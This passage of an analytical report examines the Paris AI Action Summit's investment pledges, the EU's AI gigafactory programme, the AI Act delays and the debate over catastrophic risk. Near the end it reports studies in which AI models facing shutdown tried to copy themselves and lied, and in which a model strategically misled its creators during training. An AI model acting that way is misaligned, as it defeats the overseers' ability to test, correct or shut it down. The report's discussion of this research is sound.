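| Mistral (France) | "Billions", no exact figure | Its own data centre | Not specified | Stated intention |
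| Evroc (Sweden) | No figure | A very large data centre | Not specified | Stated intention |

With the Emirati pledge at €30 billion, the sums in the table come to about €85.6 billion, €23.4 billion short of the €109 billion total. With it at €50 billion, they come to about €105.6 billion, €3.4 billion short. Mistral and Evroc could plausibly fill the smaller gap but hardly the larger one, so the Élysée must have counted the Emirati pledge at or near its maximum. Almost half of the €109 billion therefore depended on one pledge, which the French presidency itself estimated at €30 billion to €50 billion.

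Some of the money was not new. Amazon had announced more than €1.2 billion of its €6 billion at the Choose France summit of May 2024, yet the government later stated that the €109 billion came on top of €7 billion pledged for AI and data centres at that summit. If the Élysée left Amazon out, the itemised total is at most €99.6 billion and the unexplained part rises to at least €9.4 billion. Equinix opened a €350 million data centre in Meudon, just outside Paris, as the AI summit began, with the French industry minister present. If the €750 million Equinix pledged included this data centre, the company had already spent nearly half of it.

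Officials also announced some of the €109 billion again in May 2025, as part of a record €40.8 billion at Choose France. Of that, €20.8 billion "made concrete" pledges from the summit, so adding the February and May totals counts this money twice. The €20.8 billion exactly equals the combined value of three projects, with €10 billion from Brookfield, €8.5 billion for the Emirati campus and €2.3 billion from Digital Realty.

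### The comparison with Stargate

Macron presented the €109 billion as France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American plan announced three weeks earlier, according to a press report republished by BeBeez. In his speech, he said the sum was "at the right scale" and "exactly the same if we compare France to the US, as a market".

Relative to population, Macron was right that the French pledges were comparable to Stargate. France has about 68 million people and the United States about 340 million, so the $112 billion pledged to France came to roughly $1,650 per person, against $1,470 for Stargate. Stargate's backers intended to spend their money in four years, while Macron spoke of five, so the annual amounts are still close but the American one is higher, at about $370 per person against $330 in France.

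The €109 billion pledged to France compares even better with Stargate when measured against the size of each economy. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) put French output at about a tenth of American output, and a tenth of Stargate would be only $50 billion.

But Stargate was a single programme run by one group of companies, whereas the French figure included almost everything that anyone planned to build in France, down to Amazon's ordinary cloud services. Other American companies were also spending heavily outside Stargate. The five technology companies in the IEA's figures had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion in 2025. A fifth of that is $80 billion, while the French pledges averaged about $22 billion a year. Not all of the companies' spending was on AI or in the United States, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still wide.

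The Groupe d'études géopolitiques avoided this problem by starting from computing power. It suggested that France should aim for at least a tenth of the AI computing capacity in the United States. It estimated that this share would be 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028 and would cost €250 billion to €300 billion, more than twice what Macron had announced. Macron told investors that France was "back in the race", and by that standard €109 billion was modest even if all of it arrived, though a country could reasonably decide that it does not need a tenth of American capacity.

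### Macron's offer of nuclear power

Macron had a good argument for building data centres in France, which he summed up with the joke "plug, baby, plug". He told investors that the country had a surplus of low-carbon electricity, that nuclear plants supplied more than three-quarters of its power, and that operators could control how much those plants produced. He argued that France could therefore supply many data centres without taking power from its homes and factories.

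Two of the week's announcements relied on this argument. Fluidstack, a company that rents out computing power for AI, promised a supercomputer running mostly on nuclear electricity. EDF, the state-owned power company, offered four industrial sites on its own land with a combined 2 gigawatts of available power. It planned to invite expressions of interest from digital companies and identify two more sites by 2026. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reports EDF's estimate that land with a grid connection would save developers several years.

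Macron was right that France had surplus electricity but wrong that a large data centre could simply plug in. The surplus is a total for the whole country over a year, while a gigawatt campus needs as much power as a big city at a single site. The grid operator, RTE, usually has to build new lines and substations to deliver that power, which takes three or four years even under the faster procedure it later introduced.

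He seems to have understood that delay was the weak point of the offer. Investors had told him again that day that France was too slow. He promised data centres a fixed deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge, the approach France had used to restore Notre-Dame, the Paris cathedral that reopened in December 2024, five years after a fire.

### From a pledge to a data centre

A developer first needs land. Before the summit the government identified 35 suitable sites, and by May 2025 it had expanded the list to 65 by adding new regions and smaller plots. Ten of the 65 could take projects of more than 250 megawatts. Officials kept the list confidential and asked interested companies to contact Business France.

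The grid connection usually takes longest. For the biggest projects, RTE designed a "fast-track" procedure, which the French energy regulator approved on 7 May 2025. It is for sites that would draw between 400 megawatts and one gigawatt directly from the 400-kilovolt network, the motorway of the electricity system. Choose France describes four steps:

1. The government finds a site with enough land, willing local authorities and a favourable preliminary study by RTE, and temporarily reserves power there.
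2. The landowner or local development body chooses a project, which receives the reserved power along with the land.
3. The developer signs a connection contract and provides technical and financial guarantees. In return, RTE guarantees a large amount of power by a set date.
4. The developer and RTE carry out their studies, obtain permits and build.

The contract in the third step is much better evidence of a serious project than a speech at a summit, because the developer has something to lose. Earlier requests are weaker evidence because companies apply for power as early as they can, before they have finally decided to invest, according to Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026). In the United States, some file the same project with several grid operators. The consultancy thinks the industry is in effect artificially "reserving" the grid, which makes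 future demand look larger than it will be.

Planning permission falls under a separate scheme. In April 2026, after two years of debate, the French parliament passed a law on simplifying economic life that lets industrial-scale data centres qualify as "projects of major national interest". The state can then change the local planning documents itself and issue the building permit with the local authority's agreement. It can also give the project priority for a grid connection and safeguard its permission to build where protected species live. The government had wanted this status for data centres since before the summit, but developers went without it for most of the first 14 months afterwards. White & Case's *Data centers and French sovereignty* (2026) points out that the draft law let a data centre qualify through its importance for national sovereignty without defining what that meant.

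The developer must also find chips, customers and lenders, which depend on one another. A bank will lend against a long lease with a reliable tenant, but a tenant wants to know when the power will arrive. Whoever runs the AI also has to buy the chips, and the pledges differ in how they account for this cost. The next table gives the announced cost per unit of planned capacity for several French projects. It includes later announcements from the press kit for Choose France (2026) and from Le Monde Informatique's *ETIX investit 100 M€ dans ses data centers de proximité en France* (2026), because more of these give both cost and capacity.

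| Project | Announced cost | Capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETIX, small regional sites (2026) | €0.1 billion | 12 megawatts | About €8 billion |
| Prologis, four sites near Paris (2025) | About €5.4 billion | 584 megawatts | About €9 billion |
| Brookfield, Cambrai (2025) | More than €10 billion | Up to 1 gigawatt | About €10 billion |
| SoftBank, northern France (2026) | €45 billion | 3.1 gigawatts | About €15 billion |
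| Nebius, Béthune (2026) | More than €8 billion | 240 megawatts | About €33 billion |
| United Arab Emirates (2025) | €30 billion to €50 billion | Up to 1 gigawatt | €30 billion to €50 billion |

The most likely explanation for these differences is that the cheaper projects cover only land, buildings, power and cooling, while the expensive ones also include the computers. Nebius sells computing services and has to fill its site with chips, whereas Prologis is a landlord. The €109 billion therefore combines empty buildings with fully equipped ones. A landlord's €10 billion might lead a tenant to spend another €20 billion or more on equipment, so total spending could exceed €109 billion if companies built everything. The landlord's €10 billion could equally go towards buildings that are never rented.

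Fluidstack's €10 billion can only have been a first instalment. The company planned about 500,000 advanced chips for its first phase, which works out at €20,000 per chip. Nvidia's leading AI chips cost more than that, even without counting the cost of a building.

### Progress by late 2026

The Emirati campus is the most advanced of the largest projects. MGX is building it with Bpifrance, Mistral and the chip company Nvidia at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris. Its planned capacity has grown from one gigawatt to 1.4 gigawatts by 2030. The first stage, costing €8.5 billion, is due to open in 2028. On 26 January 2026 the partners and RTE signed France's first fast-track grid connection agreement, and by June the site was under construction. MGX and Bpifrance were then about to choose a second site, which would cost about €7.5 billion. The two sites account for €16 billion, about a third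 of the €50 billion that the Élysée appears to have counted.

Brookfield's data-centre company, Data4, plans a campus at Cambrai in northern France with at least 300 megawatts at first and eventually up to a gigawatt. Brookfield expected work to start in 2026. In June 2026 it raised its French pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion and added a second site at nearby Escaudain, which it won through a government selection process. It can probably afford this, since it had already invested more than €150 billion worldwide in digital infrastructure, renewable power and chip factories, according to Capacity Media's *Brookfield pledges €20bn to energise France's AI infrastructure ambitions*. That same month, the government described Fouju as under construction but did not say the same of Cambrai.

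Fluidstack dropped its one-gigawatt project at Bosquel, a village in the Somme, after winning several larger contracts in the United States, according to a March 2026 Bloomberg report cited in The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). It also left a second project, south of Paris, that was linked to Mistral. The Bosquel supercomputer was supposed to be running in 2026, but that date was wrong well before the company left, because RTE was aiming to connect the site in 2028 or 2029, even on its fast track.

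The local authorities reopened the Bosquel site to other bidders and found a replacement within three months. StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026) names the replacement as a joint venture between the French company Sesterce and Japan's SoftBank, which owns the majority. This counts in favour of the government's approach, because the land and reserved power stayed with the site when Fluidstack left, and the next developer did not have to start from scratch.

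The smaller pledges were easier to keep. By May 2025 Digital Realty had begun building a €300 million data centre in Marseille and had a permit for a €2 billion campus at Dugny, north of Paris. Prologis had secured 184 of its planned 584 megawatts, though it does not expect the full capacity to be running until 2035. Both companies were already building data centres in France and would probably have built some of these projects without the summit.

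At a meeting with the industry on 30 January 2026, government officials reported that developers had secured 26 of 63 suitable sites. The Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) adds that companies were looking for 28.6 gigawatts and had both a site and a commitment on the grid connection for 5.8. That is a fifth of what they wanted, but more than eight times the 683 megawatts that EY (2026) reports for all data centres in the Paris market at the end of 2024.

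By June, 11 of the 13 companies that had announced projects at the AI summit or at Choose France events had secured at least one site. This figure doesn't measure investment, since a firm with one small plot counts as much as MGX. Officials put the power secured by the end of 2025 at 6 gigawatts in one part of the June press kit and 15 in another. The larger number is close to the 14 gigawatts that RTE had allocated to data centres of all kinds by November 2025, so it probably includes projects unrelated to the summit. RTE had already signed for 4.5 gigawatts by September 2024, five months before Macron's announcement.

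A site can also secure power years before using it. RTE designed the fast track to connect sites in 2028 or 2029, and even the first stage at Fouju is not due until 2028. Of the gigawatt campuses, only Fluidstack's was supposed to be running on its new connection in 2026.

Local opposition is another possible cause of delay. Boursorama's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026) describes giant data centres as welcome to some people in the areas that would host them and unpopular with others. EY warns that local resistance and zoning rules can slow or stop a project, and that land and electricity are getting harder to find, especially north of Paris. The government included local acceptance among its criteria for choosing sites. But since it kept the list of sites secret, it can only have meant acceptance by mayors and other officials, and people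 living nearby may learn of a project much later. At the January meeting, the government and the industry agreed to do more work on four subjects, including relations with local authorities.

### The pledges of June 2026

At Choose France on 1 June 2026, the government announced 71 foreign projects worth €93 billion, another record. This total is separate from the €109 billion and covers the whole economy, including medicines, warehouses and an e-sports tournament. The main AI infrastructure projects account for about €80 billion of it.

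SoftBank made by far the largest pledge. It plans to spend €45 billion on 3.1 gigawatts at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain by 2031, and up to €75 billion on 5 gigawatts across France. The €93 billion total can include only the €45 billion, because the main AI pledges would exceed €109 billion if the €75 billion were counted. This difference probably explains why *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher total for the same event. That total is easy to confuse with the 2025 figure, but it covers different pledges.

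Some pledges may have been counted in both years. In 2026 the government seems to have correctly counted only the €10 billion that Brookfield added to its earlier pledge. But it also counted €7.5 billion for MGX's second site, which may already have been covered by the agreement with the Emirates for up to €50 billion.

SoftBank also has large commitments outside France. Fortune (2026) reports that in March it announced a data-centre project in Ohio that could cost $500 billion, in addition to Stargate, which has the same projected cost. Partners and lenders would pay for much of this, but SoftBank will still have to choose what to build first, and Fluidstack had just chosen the United States. Chang reports that officials and investors were warning that a shortage of grid capacity and slow permits could delay the French projects.

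Data centres again featured prominently at a Choose France event for French companies on 23 November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026). ETIX, a French operator, promised €100 million for 12 megawatts of extra capacity at four sites. The project is tiny next to SoftBank's, but ETIX said it would pay for it with bank refinancing and its own capital, while few of the February 2025 pledges came with funding details.

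### Jobs and growth

Data centres employ many people during construction but few afterwards. SoftBank expects its €45 billion to create about 8,600 construction jobs but only 900 direct jobs in operation, or one for every €50 million. Nebius expects about 120 jobs from more than €8 billion, or about one for every €67 million. At the same event, Amazon promised more than 3,000 permanent jobs from €400 million spent on warehouses, or about one for every €130,000.

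The companies' job forecasts for the 2025 pledges look better, partly because they include indirect jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Brookfield predicted that investing more than €10 billion at Cambrai would create nearly 4,000 direct and indirect jobs. Indirect jobs are much harder to verify than jobs on site.

France also imports most of the equipment. If a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about €10 billion without computers and €33 billion with them, computers account for roughly two-thirds of the cost of a finished site. The best AI chips come from American companies that make them in Asia, so much of the money invested in France would leave the country almost at once. The government is trying to keep more of it through suppliers in France. The French company Schneider Electric plans a factory with SoftBank in Dunkirk to make prefabricated parts for data centres, with 350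 jobs, and the French computer maker Bull is to do some of the work on AI servers in Angers with Foxconn of Taiwan.

Defenders of the pledges point more to electricity and computing power than to jobs inside the data centres. They argue that France has spare electricity and needs steady customers for it, who would also help pay for new nuclear plants and renewables. They also expect local computing power to help French start-ups, researchers and manufacturers use AI. Sikander Rashid, Brookfield's head of Europe, said that Europe had to invest early in the infrastructure behind AI services if it wanted to lead. The electricity argument is strong for as long as the surplus lasts. The argument about start-ups is weaker, because they can rent computing power over the internet from other countries, and a data centre in the Somme may not be cheaper.

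France also had little other investment to celebrate. Banque des Territoires' *Énergie, datacenters* (2026) summarises a review of the first half of 2026 by Trendeo, a firm that tracks investment in France. Trendeo found that announcements of new factories were dwindling and that data centres had become the main target of investment. It saw this as a chance for France to reposition itself. However, a country with few other large projects may accept poor terms for the ones it can get.

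### Foreign owners and French sovereignty

Most of the money is foreign, although French ministers have repeatedly presented the data centres as a gain for national sovereignty, meaning the ability to use AI without depending on other countries. Among the February 2025 pledges with a published sum, only Iliad's €3 billion came from a French company, and it made up about 3% of the itemised total. Even if all the money not itemised were French, foreign investors would account for at least three-quarters of the €109 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, later described the French offer as built on other people's money.

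Foreign ownership is normal for a large investment, and it has some advantages. If demand for AI collapses, investors in Abu Dhabi and Toronto will lose more than French taxpayers will. The buildings will be in France, under the authority of French courts and regulators. Mistral is a partner in the Fouju campus and should get computing power that it could not have paid for alone.

But the owner of a data centre decides who may rent its computers and at what price, and can leave. Fluidstack presented its project as a contribution to France's "digital sovereignty", then abandoned it 13 months later for better business in the United States. American law can also require American companies to hand over data that they store abroad, including a French hospital's data in an Amazon data centre near Paris. And almost every project in the €109 billion that is meant to train or run large models will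 need chips designed by Nvidia or another American company.

*AI servers a la carte* (2025), a note from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, explains the Emirates' investment as a way to become a leader in AI, benefit from European expertise and strengthen their ties with the EU. These aims are compatible with France's for now. MGX and SoftBank were also among the original investors in Stargate, the American plan that Macron had set out to match, so the biggest pledges to France in 2025 and 2026 both came from backers of that plan.

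In the speech in which he thanked the foreign investors, Macron also urged European companies to "buy European", as he said Americans, Chinese and Indians would do with a good domestic product. France could have attached such a condition to its help, for example by reserving part of each fast-track site's computing power for European users. The fast-track procedure's four steps require land, local consent and financial guarantees, but they do not require the developer to serve any French customers.

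## The European investment programmes announced in Paris

Two programmes announced at the summit covered Europe as a whole. On 10 February 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, presented €150 billion in private money for AI. The next day Ursula von der Leyen launched the European Commission's InvestAI, which aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion, a total that counts money attracted from others as well as the Commission's own. The €200 billion includes the Initiative's €150 billion.

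### How the €200 billion adds up

Von der Leyen said in her speech to the summit that €50 billion would come on top of the Champions' €150 billion, making "a total of 200 billion euros", according to the newspaper BusinessDay. The European Commission's written release, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), gives only the total and leaves out the Champions, so it is easy to read the whole €200 billion as the Commission's own plan. When the computing magazine Communications of the ACM later asked about the private share, a Commission spokesperson pointed to the Champions.

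The Champions are led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. More than 60 companies joined at the launch, including Airbus, ASML, Siemens, Volkswagen and Mistral, but most are better seen as supporters than as sources of the €150 billion. According to the Champions' press release, which the trade magazine Electronic Specifier published as *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, the money would come from more than 20 international investors, including Blackstone, KKR, EQT and General Catalyst. They had "earmarked" it for use over five years, provided that Europe created a suitable framework for AI and offered viable investments.

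An investor who earmarks money on those terms can withdraw it without breaking a promise. Funds like these also invest in European technology every year, so some of the €150 billion would probably have come without the summit.

The Commission assigned €20 billion of the remaining €50 billion to a fund for AI gigafactories and did not itemise the other €30 billion. In its release, it also mentioned €10 billion of European and national support for "AI factories", smaller computing centres built around public supercomputers, but the EU had announced these earlier. If officials counted that €10 billion towards the €50 billion, the unexplained part falls to €20 billion.

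Not even the €20 billion fund was purely public, because the Commission wanted other investors to put money into it. The EU's initial contribution would come from three programmes that already had budgets:

- Digital Europe, which pays for digital technology
- Horizon Europe, which pays for research
- InvestEU, which supports investment by taking on some of the risk

Member states could add money from their cohesion funds, which normally go to poorer regions. The EU therefore started InvestAI with redirected money and committed no new money in Paris.

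### From absorbing losses to buying computing time

Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, whose machines are too expensive for any one country. The Commission planned four sites and wanted companies of every size to be able to train very large models there.

It first proposed a "layered" fund, with shares that carried different levels of risk. The EU's share would make the others safer, usually by absorbing the first losses. Suppose the EU put €1 billion into a €5 billion site and private investors put in the rest. If the site turned out to be worth only €4 billion, the EU would lose its whole contribution, and the private investors would lose money only if the value fell further.

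By 2026 the EU had changed its funding method. In January its governments adopted Regulation 2026/150, which allowed public bodies either to help pay for the computers or to commit to buying computing time from a finished site. The body in charge is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. It had earlier planned to let each group of bidders choose between the two options, but the competition it opened in July 2026 offered only the purchase of computing time.

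Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a winning consortium has up to 18 months to prepare its site and pass a technical audit. Public payments begin only after it passes the audit and continue for five years. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match it. The consortium pays all other costs, including the building and running costs.

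| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payments, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payments, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum from participating countries | Same as the EU | Same as the EU |

This is safer for taxpayers than the original plan, since they pay nothing if a consortium fails to build and receive computing time if it succeeds. It is less attractive to investors. In its first phase, a large site would receive about €80 million a year from the EU and participating countries combined, and a medium one about €40 million. But EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow, but the owners still bear the loss if they don't find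 other customers.

The change also affects how to read the competition's headline figure of about €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. But sites earn the public €10 billion only after they open. Seven sites at €4 billion to €5 billion each would cost €28 billion to €35 billion, and the consortia have to finance nearly all of that at the start.

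Most of the public money is uncertain. EuroHPC has up to €1 billion under the EU budget that ends in 2027. It hopes for another €4 billion from the 2028–2034 budget, which governments had not yet adopted when the competition opened. With matching national money, the firm public commitment for all seven sites is about €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. The 17% limit may also reduce the later payments. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend nearly €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone, more than EuroHPC's minimum estimate for a whole gigafactory.

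### The chips and who may use them

In Paris the Commission promised about 100,000 of the latest AI chips at each site, four times as many as at the AI factories then under construction. The 2026 minimum is lower for four of the seven sites, and EuroHPC now counts chips in "H100 equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, so one newer chip counts as several. Because bidders are supposed to install the newest hardware, a site could meet the target with far fewer than 100,000 physical chips.

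To open, a medium gigafactory needs only slightly more computing capacity than JUPITER, the German supercomputer that is the most powerful of the existing AI factories. EuroHPC estimates JUPITER's capacity at about 24,000 H100s. Bidders may build more, but doing so does not raise the ceiling on public payments.

A gigafactory is also much smaller than a gigawatt campus. After expansion, medium sites must support at least 120 megawatts of computing and large sites at least 150. At those minimums, all seven sites together would need about 930 megawatts, less than the 1.4 gigawatts planned for Fouju alone.

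The EU and participating countries will pass their share of the computing time to public-interest users such as researchers, public administrations and small companies. They will buy two types of service. One is a managed platform on which scientists and developers can train or adapt their own models, with direct access to the machines for experts. The other offers ready-made models to organisations without AI specialists. At first, large sites must devote 60% of the publicly bought time to the platform and 40% to ready-made models, while medium sites must split it equally.

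Commercial customers can come from anywhere. A company under European control must coordinate each project, and core data must stay in the EU. But large foreign cloud companies may rent capacity as "anchor customers" and resell it, and EuroHPC exempts their services from its general sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC still requires the site to screen the end users, and a public oversight body must approve access for foreign organisations that raise security concerns.

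In its commentary *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the European digital policy think tank Open Future objects that the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include the American companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also questions whether European researchers and businesses will need computing on this scale. EuroHPC answers that large customers bring in revenue early, and that bidders must have a dated plan for moving from this dependence to a wider European customer base. This is reasonable business planning, but a site full of profitable foreign customers will have little incentive to replace them.

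The chips will mostly be American as well. According to a Commission text republished by CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, following the EU's trade deal with the United States. EuroHPC expects a European software system within four years of opening but only encourages bidders to consider European chips.

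### Progress by December 2026

The Commission first asked for informal, non-binding expressions of interest, with a deadline of 20 June 2025. It received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, and von der Leyen called the response overwhelming.

In slides from that spring, EuroHPC JU planned to open the formal competition in the last quarter of 2025. It first needed a budget, clearer state aid rules and a change to its founding regulation, which did not yet cover gigafactories. By the time the Commission and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, agreed to help bidders prepare, the opening date had moved to early 2026 and the number of sites had changed to "up to five", as Commersant reported. The competition opened on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites.

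The original closing date was 12 November. In October the Commission extended it to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids in the last few days, so the lack of offers was weak evidence of failure. A second extension, announced on 5 November, moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). This points to a more serious problem, because some countries that wanted a gigafactory had evidently not yet found their share of the funding.

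Several groups had prepared bids:

- Scaleway, a French cloud company, leads AION, which has the chip designer SiPearl, Hugging Face and Inria among its partners. Lockwood, who keeps notes on the consortia, gives its eventual goal as 200 megawatts and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s.
- Telefónica leads a Spanish-Portuguese group with a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, starting at 54 megawatts.
- Portugal has a bid based at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).
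- Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton joined forces for a Nordic-Baltic site, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported in mid-November.

In early December 2026, almost 22 months after the summit, the EU had not chosen any sites. EuroHPC JU expected to select the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the Commission's target was mid-2028. That target was already tight, and the February deadline makes it tighter for the medium sites.

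The private €150 billion is even harder to track. A spokeswoman for the Champions told Communications of the ACM that the main investors "stand ready to activate" the money but gave no further details, and EU officials declined to be interviewed about their progress in finding contributors. Without a list of investments, nobody outside the group can tell how much its members have spent or how much of that they would have spent anyway.

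### Adding the French and European totals

The combined total is €309 billion only if France's €109 billion and the Commission's €200 billion have no money in common. If all the money pledged to France is also counted in the European total, the combined total is €200 billion. The published lists are not detailed enough to show where the true figure falls between the two.

Some overlap is very likely, because France is part of Europe and the Champions did not exclude it. Mistral belonged to the Champions, and its planned data centre was in the French total. Scaleway is part of the Iliad group, which had pledged €3 billion to France for AI infrastructure. If Iliad spends some of that on AION, that money could be counted in both the French pledges and the private investment the EU expects for its gigafactories.

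The totals can also count the same money twice. For example, a venture fund might invest €100 million in a French AI company, which then spends it on a data centre near Paris. The investment would count towards the Champions' figure and the data centre towards the French one, so together they would include €200 million, although only €100 million is new money.

Public money can also be counted twice, though on a smaller scale. France planned to contribute €100 million to the gigafactories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That contribution is part of the national money in the €30 billion, so including it in a separate tally of French spending would count it twice. Adding the €30 billion to the €20 billion announced for gigafactories in 2025 would also overstate the total, because the €30 billion is a later budget for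 an enlarged version of the same programme.

### Simpler rules and the AI Act

The Champions coupled their investment with a call for simpler AI regulation at their launch, according to BeBeez's *Europe's AI push* (2025). General Catalyst says that talks with Macron, von der Leyen and other European leaders followed immediately. Macron publicly agreed with the Champions, telling the summit that Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world.

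The AI Act's timetable changed after the summit. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

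The EU's turn towards simplification began before Macron's speech, with Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness in September 2024 and the "Competitiveness Compass", a plan the Commission published two weeks before the summit. On 11 February 2025, the day the leaders met in Paris, the Commission also decided to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Officials must have prepared that decision beforehand, so the date is probably a coincidence.

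The delay also had a practical cause. Companies were supposed to show they met the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies were late in producing them. American pressure on EU digital rules also continued throughout 2025.

The Champions' influence is easier to trace than Macron's. In July 2025 they organised an open letter in which the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused that month, then proposed its own delay four months later. The lobbying may have worked, but the late standards gave the Commission a good reason to delay anyway. Macron's speech probably helped by showing that a large member state would support a delay.

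The postponement did not affect the main duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025 as planned. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing severe risks.

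## The charge that Paris ignored catastrophic risk, and the replies

The AI Act requires developers to assess severe risks that the leaders in Paris hardly discussed. Many AI safety researchers thought this was the summit's worst failure. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the statement. Before the summit, its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told AFP in an interview carried by The News International that France had "the opportunity to really lead the rest of the world". Afterwards he said the organisers almost seemed to be trying to undo Bletchley.

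The critics made several separate complaints, and one can accept some without the others. For example, someone who thinks loss of control over AI is unlikely may still want a summit to finish the work the previous one began.

### How serious the danger was

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell relied partly on experiments from December 2024. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, gave leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried unsuccessfully to copy themselves to a new server, and sometimes lied when researchers asked why. The same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed a version of Anthropic's model Claude strategically misleading its creators during training. Russell said people had been writing about exactly these things for ten years. Bengio thought the recent research showed models acquiring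 an unintended goal of self-preservation.

The Apollo researchers built a situation that gave the models a reason to deceive, so their results show what models could do under pressure, not how often they would do it in ordinary use. The results still matter to anyone who relies on safety tests, because a model that can mislead its testers may pass a test it should fail.

The argument about misuse applied even if models had no goals of their own. When Bengio presented his safety report at the École normale supérieure on 6 February, he said that "proof is steadily appearing" of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper.

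Bengio argued for the precautionary principle, under which governments take preventive measures against a grave danger before scientists agree about it. UN declarations on the environment and the rules on human cloning use this principle. Russell wanted to go further. In an interview for The Standard's *AI risks*, he said that AI systems must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm, which would put the burden of proof on developers. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained to Transformer that the draft statement ignored the security risks of "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems more capable than any that existed, although the heads of the top companies admitted that what they were building could end all life on Earth.

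In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent had given a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance of a society-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These figures are opinions that nobody can check against past cases, but even a much smaller chance would justify spending a good deal to reduce it. Russell called the statement's failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

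The Paris agenda left out the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. Anne Bouverot explained the omission in an interview published shortly before the summit: "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT. "There was a bit of a science fiction moment," she said, and that the discussion had since moved on.

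Her critics soon made this remark sound harsher. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and wrote after the summit that her dismissal had set the event's tone. In the interview, however, she was describing the public mood in late 2023. She may have been blunter on stage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, but he did not quote a speaker. The retellings are unfair to her remark but less so to her position, because "no evidence" is a stronger claim than anything she said about science fiction.

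Bouverot also said that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. The *International AI Safety Report* gives her some support, since the experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time was not capable enough to escape human control. They disagreed about the following years, which left governments with the report's "evidence dilemma" of whether to act early or wait for proof. Bengio's principle is meant for this situation, but it gives no guidance on how much precaution is enough, and people can use it to oppose almost any new technology.

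The summit did not have to resolve that disagreement, because the measures on offer, such as testing models and agreeing on danger levels, would have done little harm if the fears turned out to be groundless. Bouverot also responded only to the concern about loss of control. The evidence on biological and cyber misuse was already stronger, and she did not explain why leaders should spend so little time on those risks.

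### What Seoul had left for Paris

Governments at the Seoul summit had planned to produce proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit, but the Paris signatories did not mention them. Tegmark complained to the Financial Times that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined" (quoted in MacCarthy, 2025, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*).

People can make this complaint without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Wildeford argued in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that summits exist so that governments can work out together where AI is going and say what they want from developers, which companies and single governments cannot do. Bengio thought the Bletchley and Seoul summits had "moved the needle", though not nearly far enough. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, warned before the Paris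 summit that "commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words".
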